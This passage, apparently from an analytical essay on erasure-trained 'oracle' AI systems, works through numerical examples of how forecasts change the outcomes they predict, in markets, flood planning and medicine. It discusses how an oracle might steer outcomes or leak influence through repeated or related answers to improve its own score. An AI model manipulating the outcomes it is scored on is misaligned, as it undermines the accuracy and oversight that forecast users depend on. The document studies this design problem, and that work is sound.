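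E(F | E₁) = 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62.

This is mostly a forecast of what happens when people read the second oracle. Longer chains make the problem worse. If a is the answer of the next oracle in line, each oracle's best answer is

0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6a) + 0.1a = 3.78 + 0.64a.

With two oracles in reserve the first one answers 8.66, with three 9.32 and with five 10.02. The limit is 10.5, the self-consistent answer.

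Users can get around an erasure even with only one oracle. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think that in practice people would want every answer and would put an erased question to the same system again, perhaps reworded. If they keep asking until a reply gets through, and the system always gives the same forecast, then every erased answer is scored against what happens to a company whose forecast people have read. The system then settles at 10.5, as an ordinary oracle might.

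Asking the same system again also weakens the safety argument for erasure. With separate oracles, the first still can't influence the profit used to score it. A single system can, because its reply to the reworded question reaches investors and changes the profit used to score its erased reply. If the system can detect this connection, it may score best with a forecast that makes the company's profit easy to predict. Rubi and Johannes describe this as information about the hidden answer leaking into the world through related answers, and they expect it to push training towards self-consistent predictions. The leak would be worst for the questions people most want answered, because they are also the most likely to be asked again.

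The designers could instead score the oracle only when every repetition of a question is erased. That restores the right quantity, but it makes training examples very rare. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being erased and somebody asks five times, only one such question in 100,000 would produce a score. The oracle would also be predicting what somebody does after asking five times and getting no answer, which may be quite different from what they would do if they had never asked. It would be simpler to forbid repetition, provided that people obey.

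### Other oracles

One company's rule against asking twice doesn't bind other companies. Rubi and Johannes imagine that two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, each have an erasure-trained oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but its prediction assumes that people will see the other oracle's answer.

Suppose a batch of chips costs $100 if buyers see no forecast, and 70 + 0.5m dollars if they see forecasts with an average of m. A single oracle would predict $100, and publishing that forecast would raise the price to $120. Now add the second oracle. If OpenAI's oracle is going to predict $100, DeepMind's oracle predicts $120, because buyers will see OpenAI's forecast even if DeepMind's disappears. OpenAI's oracle then predicts $130, DeepMind's $135, and so on. The forecasts stop changing only when both are $140, because 70 +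 0.5 × 140 = 140. A one-in-a-hundred chance that the other forecast disappears as well lowers this only slightly, to about $139.

Publishing each answer has restored the influence that erasing the other was meant to remove. Both forecasts are accurate once people read them, and in that respect they seem better than $100. But neither company has learned what chips would cost without the forecasts, which have raised the price by $40. If a market has several self-consistent prices, the two oracles may also settle on one that suits nobody. Rubi and Johannes point out that the pair is in effect searching for a self-consistent price, although neither oracle was trained to do so.

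They go further and say that only self-consistent answers are stable in this situation. That is true if buyers who lose one forecast rely entirely on the other, as in the example above, but not in general. Suppose each published forecast o separately adds 0.25 × (o − 60) dollars to the basic price of $100. Two published forecasts of $140 still produce a price of $140, but erasing one removes half of their combined influence. Each oracle therefore answers $113.33, and the price after both have published is $126.67. Ten oracles with the same total influence would each answer about $132.73, because hiding one forecast out of ten makes little difference. The answers approach $140 as the number of oracles grows.

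If one random draw decided both erasures, the two answers would always disappear together, and each oracle would predict $100 again. But competitors might not agree to share a draw, and sharing one would not hide anyone else's forecasts. Bank analysts and trading programs also influence prices, and they continue to do so during an erasure. Often this is no problem, since a buyer who wants to know next month's price has no reason to imagine a month without bank analysts. It becomes a problem when the other forecasts are close substitutes for the hidden one.

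### What takes the place of the answer

Something always fills the place of an erased answer, even if it is only a blank screen. Armstrong's simulation of four oracles releases the value zero when an answer is erased, and the erasure-trained oracle learns to answer 1. Armstrong chose zero, and his formula gives the result for other values.

| Value released in an erasure | Answer the oracle learns | Average outcome once people read that answer | Reading gap |
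|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 4.22 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The simulated market is the same and the oracle is perfectly trained in every row, yet its answer ranges from −4 to 4. At the two self-consistent values, −2 and 4, the reading gap disappears because releasing the stand-in has the same effect as releasing the oracle's own answer. Releasing 2.5 would be a particularly bad choice because that value represents cheating in the simulation, so the owner would set off the cheat at every erasure.

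Showing no forecast is also different from showing a forecast of zero. If a faulty website displayed erased forecasts as zeros, the fictional company that earns 6 when no forecast is shown would earn only 4.2 in those rounds, and the oracle would learn to answer 4.2 instead of 6.

A newspaper with no new forecast to print might reprint last week's. Suppose the owner of Armstrong's oracle reuses the previous answer in the same way and lets the oracle learn afresh each time. Starting from zero, the answers go 1, 2, 3.67, 4.22, 3.79 and eventually settle at 4. This is the same self-consistent answer that the oracle ignoring its own influence usually reached, because the oracle's earlier answers have shaped the outcomes on which it trains.

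People may also react to the missing forecast itself. A random erasure carries no information about the hidden answer, but readers who don't know it was random may suspect the owner of suppressing bad news. Even readers who do know may put off a purchase until the next forecast arrives. Suppose this hesitation lowers the average share price in the court case from $4 to $3.50 whenever a forecast goes missing. The oracle then learns to answer $3.50, which is right for a market waiting for a forecast but not for one that never expected any. Holtman's version, in which the oracle always predicts how people behave in front of a blank screen, has the same ambiguity.

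The effect probably grows as people come to rely on the oracle. A hospital that has used its forecasts for ten years may treat a patient worse when the forecast is missing than it would have treated the same patient before the oracle arrived. One partial remedy is to keep secret which questions the oracle has received, so that outsiders can't tell an erased answer from a question that was never asked. The person who asked will still know that the answer was erased.

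### A world without oracles

The oracle could avoid several of these problems by predicting a world in which it doesn't exist, so that nobody waits for its answer or reacts when none appears. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would still have their question and a strong reason to build an oracle to answer it. The original oracle may therefore predict that people will build a replacement, which will also predict a world without itself, and this chain again leads to a self-consistent answer.

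The chain breaks only if nobody in the imagined world can build an oracle. This removes much more influence than an erasure does, but it makes the imagined world much less like the one in which people will use the forecast. Rubi and Johannes suggest that such a world might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI, because it would have no such systems to delay. It is also hard to define what counts as an oracle. Ordinary forecasting software can influence markets, and people can create a bubble without any software, so a definition that excludes every influential prediction would exclude much of economic life.

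Training is the more serious obstacle. Designers can erase the answer in one week out of a hundred, but they can't make that week happen in a world where oracles are impossible. The system would have to infer what happens in such a world from data about ours, and nobody could check the result. Rubi and Johannes warn that without such a check, training may favour an imagined world that is easy to predict over a realistic one.

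They also propose a compromise, which is to imagine that a simpler oracle with fixed predictions has taken the place of the real one. People in that world have a forecast, so they feel less need to build another. Armstrong's zero is a very crude example. With a straight-line reaction function the benefit of a better stand-in is easy to calculate. If the slope is b and the stand-in is s, the oracle learns to answer r(s), and the reading gap is

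r(r(s)) − r(s) = b × (r(s) − s).

The gap equals the slope, b, times the stand-in's error when people read it. For the company that earns 6 without a forecast, b is 0.6. A stand-in of zero is off by 4.2, which leaves a gap of 2.52. An ordinary analyst's forecast of 10 leads to a profit of 10.2, so the oracle answers 10.2. Publishing that answer produces a profit of 10.32, so the gap is only 0.12.

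The owner can sample this world, unlike a world without oracles, just by publishing the simple forecast whenever an erasure occurs. But the oracle then no longer estimates what would happen if people had no forecast. The owner also has to choose the simple model independently of the oracle, because an oracle that could affect the choice would regain some control over the outcomes that determine its score.

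## When a wrong forecast still supports a good decision

A town on a river asks an erasure-trained oracle how likely it is to flood this winter. Without the answer, the town will do nothing, and the risk is 0.6. A flood would cause 100 units of monetary damage. A barrier would cost 10 units and cut the risk to 0.05. The oracle answers 0.6, the town reads the answer and builds the barrier, and the risk falls to 0.05.

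We can judge a prediction about a world where nobody reads it in two separate ways. We can check its accuracy by comparing it with what happens after people read it. We can also check whether those people make better decisions than they would have made without it.

The flood warning fails the accuracy test. The reading gap is −0.55, and the average squared error is 0.05 × 0.4² + 0.95 × 0.6² = 0.35. Answering 0.5 to every question would give an error of only 0.25. But the warning passes the decision test because reading it cuts the expected loss by 45, from 0.6 × 100 = 60 without a barrier to 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 with one.

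No other answer would have come true either, as long as the town takes the figure to be the risk without a barrier. For a risk p, building is worthwhile if 100p is more than 10 + 5, so if p is above 0.15. If the oracle's answer is above 0.15, the town builds and the risk falls to 0.05. Otherwise the risk stays at 0.6. A town that judged its oracle only by the accuracy of its published answers would therefore have to reject every answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* has a Covid example with the same structure, in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works.

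### Four cases on one river

Now suppose the town would have built the barrier without reading the answer. The unread risk is then 0.05, so the oracle answers 0.05. Officials read this, conclude that the river is harmless, and cancel the barrier, which returns the risk to 0.6. They save the 10 that the barrier would have cost, but their expected loss rises from 15 to 60. The answer misses by 0.55, as before, but this time reading it raises the expected loss by 45 instead of lowering it by 45. The size of the reading gap therefore doesn't show whether an answer helped.

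An answer can also pass both tests. Suppose there is no time to build a barrier, but the town can move its vehicles and archives to higher ground, which costs 5 and halves the damage. The expected loss falls from 60 to 5 + 0.6 × 50 = 35. The oracle's forecast of a 0.6 flood risk stays right because the move reduces the damage without changing the chance of a flood.

Finally, suppose the town asks the oracle to design a barrier and give the chance that the town will stay dry if it builds to that design. In an erasure nobody sees the design, so nobody builds it. If the automatic scorer records only whether the town flooded, the best-scoring answer is a 0.4 chance of staying dry for every design. If the scorer counts an unbuilt barrier as a failure, the best-scoring answer is zero for every design. Under either rule, the town can't use the answer to judge whether the barrier would work, because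 a good design and a bad one get the same number.

| Situation | Oracle's answer | What happens after reading | Effect on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town can only move its valuables | 0.6 | Flood risk stays at 0.6 | Saves 25 |
| The town builds a barrier because of the answer | 0.6 | Flood risk falls to 0.05 | Saves 45 |
| The town cancels a planned barrier because of the answer | 0.05 | Flood risk rises to 0.6 | Costs 45 |
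| The town asks whether a barrier designed by the oracle will work | The same for every design | Depends on the design | The answer is no guide |

The barrier design is a harder problem than the untested medical treatment in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Doctors can try that treatment during an erasure without seeing the oracle's answer, because the user names the treatment. The barrier plan is itself the oracle's answer, so building it during an erasure lets the answer affect the outcome used to score it. This restores the influence that erasure was supposed to remove.

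### How a small change in the answer can reverse the choice

Few towns are certain to build a barrier or certain not to. Let q be the probability that the town would build one without reading the answer. The oracle then answers

0.05q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.55q.

If the officials still take this figure to be the risk without a barrier, they build when it is above 0.15, which happens when q is below about 0.82. At q = 0.8 the answer is 0.16, which is far below the true risk without a barrier but still high enough for the officials to build, and building reduces their expected loss by 9. At q = 0.85 the answer is about 0.13, so they cancel the project and their expected loss rises by about 38.

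In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin describe this mismatch in forecasts that officials use to allocate limited help. Ordinary scoring rules penalise a large error more than a small one, even though the large error may leave the decision unchanged and the small one may move someone across the threshold for getting help. If the officials in the flood example find out q, they can avoid being misled, because a forecast of 0.13 is alarming if it already assumes that the barrier will very likely be in place.

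### Accurate forecasts that lead to harm

Acting on a forecast can make it look more accurate by harming the people it describes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre offers radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse chance. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who don't.

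An invented example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with it and 20 per cent without it. Researchers often judge such models by discrimination, which is how often the model gives aVpatient who survived a better chance than one who died, counting ties as half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 under the old policy to 0.71 under the new one because more of the patients with poor forecasts die.

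In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised discrimination by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They also proved that if a treatment helps every group and doctors start reserving it for patients with good forecasts, discrimination can't get worse. Whether that change is harmful depends on the old policy, because patients with poor forecasts lose a useful treatment if doctors used to treat everyone, while patients with good forecasts gain one if doctors used to treat nobody.

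Worse discrimination can also be a sign that forecasts helped. Suppose some river towns are told their flood risk is 0.6 and build barriers, while the rest are told theirs is 0.1 and do nothing. If the barriers bring the risk below 0.1, the towns with the highest forecast risk become the safest. A regulator who saw only that the forecasts no longer identified the towns that flood might withdraw a warning system that was working very well.

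An erasure-trained oracle at the medical centre would learn that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, because the centre treats them all by default. If the centre then stopped treating them, only 20 per cent would survive. The oracle would still rank the two groups correctly, but its 40 per cent forecast would be too high. Anyone who checked the numbers as well as the ranking would see that something had changed.

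That second check is called calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after doctors start using it only if, in each group of patients, the treatment stayed the same or doesn't affect the outcome. This is because a group's survival rate can't have changed if the same forecast matched it before and after. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after is useless for treatment decisions.

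With perfect training, an erasure-trained oracle is always calibrated for the world where nobody reads its answers. If it is also accurate for every group after people read its answers, then nobody has changed the predicted outcome by acting on them. That is a bad sign if people wanted to use the forecast to prevent the outcome, but not if they used it for something else, such as deciding when to move the town's archives.

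The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. With more facts, patients who share a forecast may differ, and gains for some could offset losses for others. The model would then look calibrated even though using it had changed many outcomes.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call the broader claim that prediction models which ignore causes are futile at best and harmful at worst overstated. They argue that a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate how likely an outcome is for a particular patient, not to establish whether changing a risk factor would help. They are right that a probability is often useful by itself. But the medical centre needed to know who would benefit from radiotherapy, and it could not learn that from any forecast of survival under the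 old policy.

### Mistakes that treatment decisions hide

Harmful forecasts are hardest to detect when acting on them removes the evidence. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction seems to have been right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10 per cent, including patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive it, and nobody at the hospital will notice if the technology later improves enough to help them.

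Erasing the forecast helps here. If doctors continue treatment by default, patients are treated even when the erased forecast was bleak, and the oracle gets a bad score if it was too pessimistic. This advantage disappears if doctors who see no forecast make an equally bleak one themselves and withdraw treatment.

Erasures can also measure whether the forecasts improve decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly choose which caregivers have access to a model and then compare their patients' outcomes. An oracle's owner can similarly compare published and erased answers by people's losses instead of forecast errors. Suppose 1,000 separate towns face the same situation as the first one, and erasures hide the answer from 100 of them. The average loss, including the cost of barriers, should be about 15 in the towns that read the answer and 60 in the others. If the floods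 are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5, so the benefit of 45 would be very clear. But the 100 towns without a warning would lose, on average, a total of 4,500 more than they would have with one.

### When the best option stays first

Sometimes people don't need the number because they only want to know which option is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a class of questions for which reading the answer doesn't change which option is best. They define it for another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. People always read its answer, so there are no erasures. One entry on the list, ∅, means the oracle gives no answer.

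Write L for the list and R(o′) for the reward that the answer o′ would earn. A question is top answer preserving if

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)],

where "argmax" means the answer in L with the highest expected reward. On the left, the oracle has given a blank and the reward measures how well each answer fits the events that follow. On the right, people read the answer. If the two sides agree, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as an erasure-trained one.

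The forecasts for the fictional companies pass an informal version of this test. If the owner publishes an honest forecast for all 26 companies, each company earns 1.3 times what it would have earned if nobody had read the forecasts. The best company earns 32.5 instead of 25, and the second earns 31.2 instead of 24. Every forecast is too low except the one for the company that earns nothing, but the order is unchanged, so an investor looking for the most profitable company will find it.

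The result is less clear-cut if the oracle names only one company, so that people see an honest forecast for that company and none for the others. If it names the company heading for a profit of 20, that company earns 26 and beats the 25 of the company that would otherwise have come first. Any company heading for 20 or more would also win if named, so the oracle can make any of six companies the winner.

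For a similar question about shares, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward that falls in equal steps from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. Under this reward, naming any of the six companies earns the full score. The question is not top answer preserving, because after a blank only one company would earn that score. The low-bandwidth oracle can therefore choose among the six on grounds that nobody specified, while an erasure-trained oracle must name the company heading for 25, which is still the winner after people read the answer. The low-bandwidth oracle would make the same choice if its reward were the profit of the company it named, since 32.5 is the highest profit available. Whether a question is top answer preserving thus depends on the reward as well as on how people react.

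Armstrong and O'Rourke warn most strongly against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. Milder reactions can also change which option is best. Suppose a famous company would earn 10 whether or not anyone reads its forecast. A small company would earn 9 if nobody reads its forecast but, under the rule for the fictional companies, 0.7 × 9 + 0.6 × 9 = 11.7 if people do. An investor who sees honest forecasts of 10 and 9 buys the famous company, which is the worse choice. The option that leads when nobody reads the forecasts stays first if the other option's gain from being read exceeds its own by less than that lead. Here the lead is 1 and the small company gains 2.7 more, so the order flips.

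In a flood, whichever road the oracle names as faster may become the slower one once drivers follow the forecast. Suppose two roads lead out of the town, and without a forecast the north road takes 20 minutes and the south road 25. The oracle names the north road, most drivers take it, and the journey now takes 45 minutes, compared with 15 on the nearly empty south road. If the oracle had named the south road, that one would have filled up instead. The forecast helps if one driver reads it in private, but it harms the town when most drivers follow it.

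### Whether the unread world is still available

Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world its reader is never in. This objection seems to apply to the flood warning too, since the town's officials always knew they would read it. Heitzig doesn't want to remove the influence of answers, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn.

Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the company raises. Heitzig assumes a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, which he treats as the case where nobody has any information. An erasure-trained oracle would therefore answer 40 per cent. By his formula, publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 31 per cent. If the founder thinks the company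 is worth her time only if its chance of success is at least 35 per cent, she will go ahead when she should stop. She can't restore the 40 per cent chance by ignoring the answer, because her investors have seen it.

The objection is convincing in the founder example but not in the flood example. Officials who read an answer of 0.6 can still leave the river alone, and the risk will then be 0.6. The answer therefore gives them the risk under one of their options. Even Heitzig's proposal, in which the oracle reports a set of values, always includes the value for the case where the oracle gives no information.

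Zezulka and Genin argue that publishing a forecast that comes true after people read it can lead to worse decisions. Their example is the pneumonia patients with asthma. Doctors who read a low-risk forecast send these patients home, and doctors who read a high-risk one treat them intensively, so both forecasts turn out wrong. Only a forecast of moderate risk can come true, because it leads to moderate care.

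A town that builds in proportion to the warning has the same problem. Suppose an answer of 0.6 leads to the full barrier and an answer of 0.3 leads to half of it, with cost and protection changing in proportion. The only self-consistent answer is about 0.31. It leads to roughly half a barrier, which costs 5.2 and leaves a flood risk of 0.31, for a total expected loss of about 36.5. The unread-world answer of 0.6 is wrong by 0.55 after people read it, but it leads to the full barrier and an expected loss of only 15.

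### What to predict when help is scarce

Zezulka and Genin think that officials who allocate help should predict the outcomes under each possible decision. Their main example is an employment service that predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time. Caseworkers use the predictions to fill a limited number of training places. Some policymakers, whom Zezulka and Genin call hawks, want to give the places to people at moderate risk because they expect training to be wasted on those at highest risk. Others, the doves, want to help those at highest risk first.

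The example is stylised, but it draws on a recent dispute in Austria. Using records from Switzerland, the same two researchers had found that people at high risk were less likely to get places on the most effective programmes, although they would have benefited most. In their projections, giving the places to people at highest risk narrowed the employment gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. On those figures, the doves' policy should satisfy the hawks as well. An ordinary risk forecast would not have shown this, because it does not estimate how much training helps.

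Write Y₁ for a person's outcome with training and Y₀ for the outcome without it. Let D be 1 if the person gets training and 0 otherwise. An ordinary forecast estimates

Y = Y₁D + Y₀(1 − D),

which mixes the effect of training with a guess about who will receive it. Zezulka and Genin describe this as predicting what happens "if you proceed as usual". Caseworkers can easily misunderstand it. A hawk may think that a high-risk client will stay unemployed whatever anyone does, and a dove may think that the client will stay unemployed unless somebody helps. Predicting Y₀ and Y₁ separately would settle the matter.

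This argument supports asking about worlds that may never happen, but it gives only limited support to erasure-trained oracles, because they too predict what happens if people proceed as usual. Their forecasts mix the outcomes with and without action, as in the flood expression 0.05q + 0.6(1 − q), where q is the chance that the town builds. Suppose one in five unemployed people gets training by default. One client has a 70 per cent risk of long-term unemployment without training and 40 per cent with it. Another has a 65 per cent risk without it and 60 per cent with it. The oracle's forecast is 64 per cent for both, although training would reduce the first client's risk by 30 percentage points and the second's by only 5.

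The town's engineers already knew what a barrier would do, so the town didn't have this problem. It only needed to know the risk without a barrier, and the oracle could forecast that because the town's default was to do nothing. A caseworker usually doesn't know how much training would help a particular client, so a forecast for a world where nobody reads it leaves out the most important part of the decision.

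Zezulka and Genin's proposal depends on an assumption that fails in Heitzig's founder example. Announcing the two predictions may change which decision people make, but it must not change what would happen under either decision. The paper mentions that doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital may become complacent and give worse care, and that a patient who overhears a frightening prediction may respond less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin consider such effects negligible if the decision-makers don't also deliver the treatment and either keep the predictions to themselves or communicate them sensitively. Those conditions are plausible in an employment office, but not for a forecast that every investor in a company will read.

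A forecast that assumes nobody will read it can still support the right decision when some people do. Suppose the residents also read the flood forecast and move enough of their property to reduce the possible damage from 100 to 70. Without the barrier, the town's expected loss is then 0.6 × 70 = 42, rather than the forecast 60. With the barrier, it is 10 + 0.05 × 70 = 13.5, including the cost of construction, so building is still clearly the better choice. The barrier would stop being worthwhile only if the residents' precautions reduced the possible damage below about 18, because it costs 10 and lowers the probability of a flood by 0.55.

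## Market forecasts and the people who trade on them

A company's shares cost $100 today. Someone asks an erasure-trained oracle what they will cost in three months, and it predicts $120. It might infer, for example, that the company will win a large contract that other traders won't hear about for two months. How useful the prediction is depends on how many people trade on it.

Suppose only one small trader sees the forecast and buys $20,000 worth of shares. Her order is too small to move the price, so she can expect her shares to be worth $24,000 in three months. For her, a world where she reads the forecast is practically the same as one where nobody does.

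Now suppose the owner publishes the answer and everyone believes it. Nobody will sell a share for $100 if it will soon be worth $120, so the price may jump to about $120 at once. When the company announces its contract two months later, the price barely moves. After three months it is still $120 on average, so the forecast was right and the reading gap is zero. But anyone who bought after the jump has earned nothing, rather than the predicted gain of $20 a share.

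The wording of the question therefore matters. Suppose the owner had asked for the percentage return from the day after the answer to the end of the three months. The oracle's answer would be 20 per cent, because in an erased round the price is still $100 on that day. After publication the return is about zero, a reading gap of −20 percentage points. Asking for the price level is safer, because a reader can compare $120 with the current price and see how much of the gain is left.

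Some of the return may remain because investors want to be paid for taking risks. If they require 2 per cent a quarter to hold this share, they will stop buying when the price reaches about $117.65. If they already expected $120 and thought the share risky enough to need a 20 per cent return, publishing the forecast will not change the price.

### How the effect grows with the money

Most audiences are larger than one trader and smaller than the whole market, and a simple model of price impact covers these cases. If every million dollars of buying raises the price by λ dollars and readers spend M million dollars, the price rises at once from 100 to 100 + λM dollars.

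Readers lose interest as the remaining gain shrinks. Suppose that together they spend n million dollars for each dollar of gain per share that they still expect. Then

M = n(120 − 100 − λM), so M = 20n / (1 + λn).

The immediate price rise is λM, which equals 20 × λn / (1 + λn). The fraction λn / (1 + λn) is the share of the predicted gain that is gone once readers finish buying. It is close to zero for a tiny audience and approaches one as the money behind the forecast grows.

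So far, the extra buying has brought the price rise forward without changing where the price ends up. But a high share price can help a company. It can raise money more cheaply, and customers and lenders may take the price as a sign of health. Suppose each extra dollar on the price just after publication adds k dollars to the price three months later. If people read the forecast, the expected price is 120 + kλM, and the reading gap is

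kλM.

For a given company, the gap is proportional to the amount of money people trade on the answer. The table uses λ = 0.1, which means $10 million of buying raises the price by $1, and k = 0.5, which is strong feedback.

| Spending per dollar of expected gain | Total spent | Price after readers buy | Return left for later buyers, without feedback | Price in three months, without feedback | Price in three months, with feedback |
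|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $100.00 | 20% | $120 | $120.00 |
| $10 million | $100 million | $110.00 | 9.1% | $120 | $125.00 |
| $190 million | $190 million | $119.00 | 0.8% | $120 | $129.50 |

These readers take the $120 at face value. Readers who understand the feedback will keep buying, because a price of $120 now leads to a price of $130 later. They stop when the current price equals the price it leads to, so P = 120 + 0.5(P − 100), which gives P = $140. The reading gap is $20. For any k below 1, the gap is 20k / (1 − k) dollars, which grows without limit as k approaches 1.

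### Forecasts that ruin a company

A forecast that a company's shares will become worthless can come true by bankrupting the company, through the same feedback working in the other direction. Suppose the company must renew a loan next month, and its lenders will refuse if the share price is below $40. If investors believe the forecast, they sell, the price falls below $40, the lenders refuse, and the company fails.

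Erasure training removes any reward for causing a bankruptcy, but an honest answer can still bankrupt a weak company. Suppose the oracle expects that, if nobody reads its forecast, the share price will be $35 in three months because bad news will come out after the lenders have renewed the company's loan. If people do read the forecast, the price falls to $35 before the renewal, the lenders refuse, and a company that would have survived goes bankrupt. Its shares end up worthless, so the reading gap is −$35.

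### A trusted oracle and a famous investor

Rubi and Johannes describe a stock market oracle that people trust so much that either of two opposite forecasts would come true. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Rubi and Johannes see a similar risk in two real prediction markets, one on whether a particular person would find a research partner and the other on whether a particular person would find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable, while a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, and either could affect whether potential partners get in touch.

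Suppose a share costs $100 and would cost $101 in three months if nobody read a forecast. An oracle's followers buy after any forecast above $100, which raises the final price by $15, and sell after any forecast below $100, which lowers it by $15. A forecast of either $116 or $86 would then come true. An oracle scored on its published answers would have to choose between them.

An erasure-trained oracle has no such choice and forecasts $101, but the followers still buy, pushing the price to $116. If the company's prospects had been slightly worse and the unread price had been $99, the followers would have sold, pushing the price to $84. A $2 difference in the forecast therefore leads to a $32 difference in the actual price. The example assumes that followers keep trusting the oracle even when prices move far beyond its forecast. In a large market, other investors would probably trade against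 them.

Warren Buffett, whose investments many people copy, is the closest human equivalent. The literature on the "prophet's paradox", another name for the self-defeating warning, uses him to show how a market forecast can either defeat or fulfil itself. Suppose Buffett buys a share at $30 and his order raises the price to $33. Other investors may still be right to buy at $33, because he could have chosen many other companies and probably expects to gain much more than 10 per cent. Their buying raises the price again, so his judgement fulfils itself, at least until the company reports its earnings.

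The effect can reverse when followers change how much an industry invests. Suppose Buffett warns that private equity funds, which buy companies not traded on a stock exchange, will earn poor returns. His followers withdraw their money, and the funds can afford only their best opportunities. In an invented example, five companies are for sale, with expected returns of 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 per cent. Funds that buy all five in equal amounts earn 12 per cent on average, while funds that can afford only the best three earn 16 per cent. An erasure-trained oracle would forecast 12 per cent, which would be 4 percentage points too low once people acted on the forecast.

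This argument is sound but limited, and it is hard to test because many other things affect private equity returns. Investors who saw the pattern often enough would also learn to expect it. The same literature includes a proposal to judge influential forecasters on predictions that nobody announces, which is very close to an erasure.

### What happens after researchers publish a pattern

Finance researchers have published hundreds of patterns that predict returns. For example, shares in companies that issue a lot of new stock tend to earn less than other shares. Each article is in effect a public forecast, so the pattern it describes should weaken as readers trade on it.

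McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this on 97 predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies, using American data up to 2013. For most predictors, they tracked a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. Such a portfolio earns more when the predictor works better.

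A fall in these earnings doesn't prove that readers caused it. Researchers who try many patterns will find some that worked only by luck, and those will stop working even if nobody reads about them. To separate the two causes, McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months. A lucky pattern should fade as soon as the original data end, but most traders can't react until the study appears.

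The average portfolio earned 0.582 per cent a month in the original data. It earned 26 per cent less than that between the end of the data and publication, and 58 per cent less after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference between the two declines, 32 per cent of the original return, to people trading on the published research. They call this a lower bound, because some traders had probably read early drafts and so caused part of the first decline.

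These figures give a rough estimate of the audience's size in the price-impact model. If luck produced 26 per cent of the original return, the other 74 per cent was real, and readers removed 32 of those 74 points, or 43 per cent. If luck played no part, they removed 58 per cent of the original return. That puts λn between about 0.8 and 1.4, near the middle row of the table, where it is 1. On this calculation, journal readers behave like a substantial group of investors but not the whole market. The calculation assumes that nothing else reduced returns after publication, which other researchers dispute.

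Several of McLean and Pontiff's other results fit the idea that readers were responsible. After publication, people traded the relevant shares more heavily and bet more against those that were overpriced according to the predictors. Returns fell less for shares that were risky or difficult to trade. But the response was slow. Returns in the first two years after publication were about as low as they had been just before it, and the largest declines came in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for single years are imprecise, but they show nothing like the immediate jump to $120.

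### Whether readers caused the decline

Trading became much cheaper over the same decades, which could have weakened the patterns whether or not anyone read the studies. McLean and Pontiff tried to rule this out by comparing each portfolio with the average of all the portfolios in the same month. Returns after publication were still 53 per cent below their original level.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, give the strongest reason to doubt that publication causes most of the decline in a predictor's returns. They had a computer build about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using economic theory. For each of about 200 published predictors, they picked out the ratios that had predicted returns well in the years the original study covered. After those years, the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their original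 returns, and the computer-built ratios kept 51 per cent. If publication had caused most of the decline, the computer-built ratios should have held up better.

The ratios are an imperfect control group. Many of them capture the same things as published predictors, such as investment and share issues, so traders who acted on a published study may have made similar unpublished ratios less predictive too. Investment firms can also find such ratios themselves by searching company accounts.

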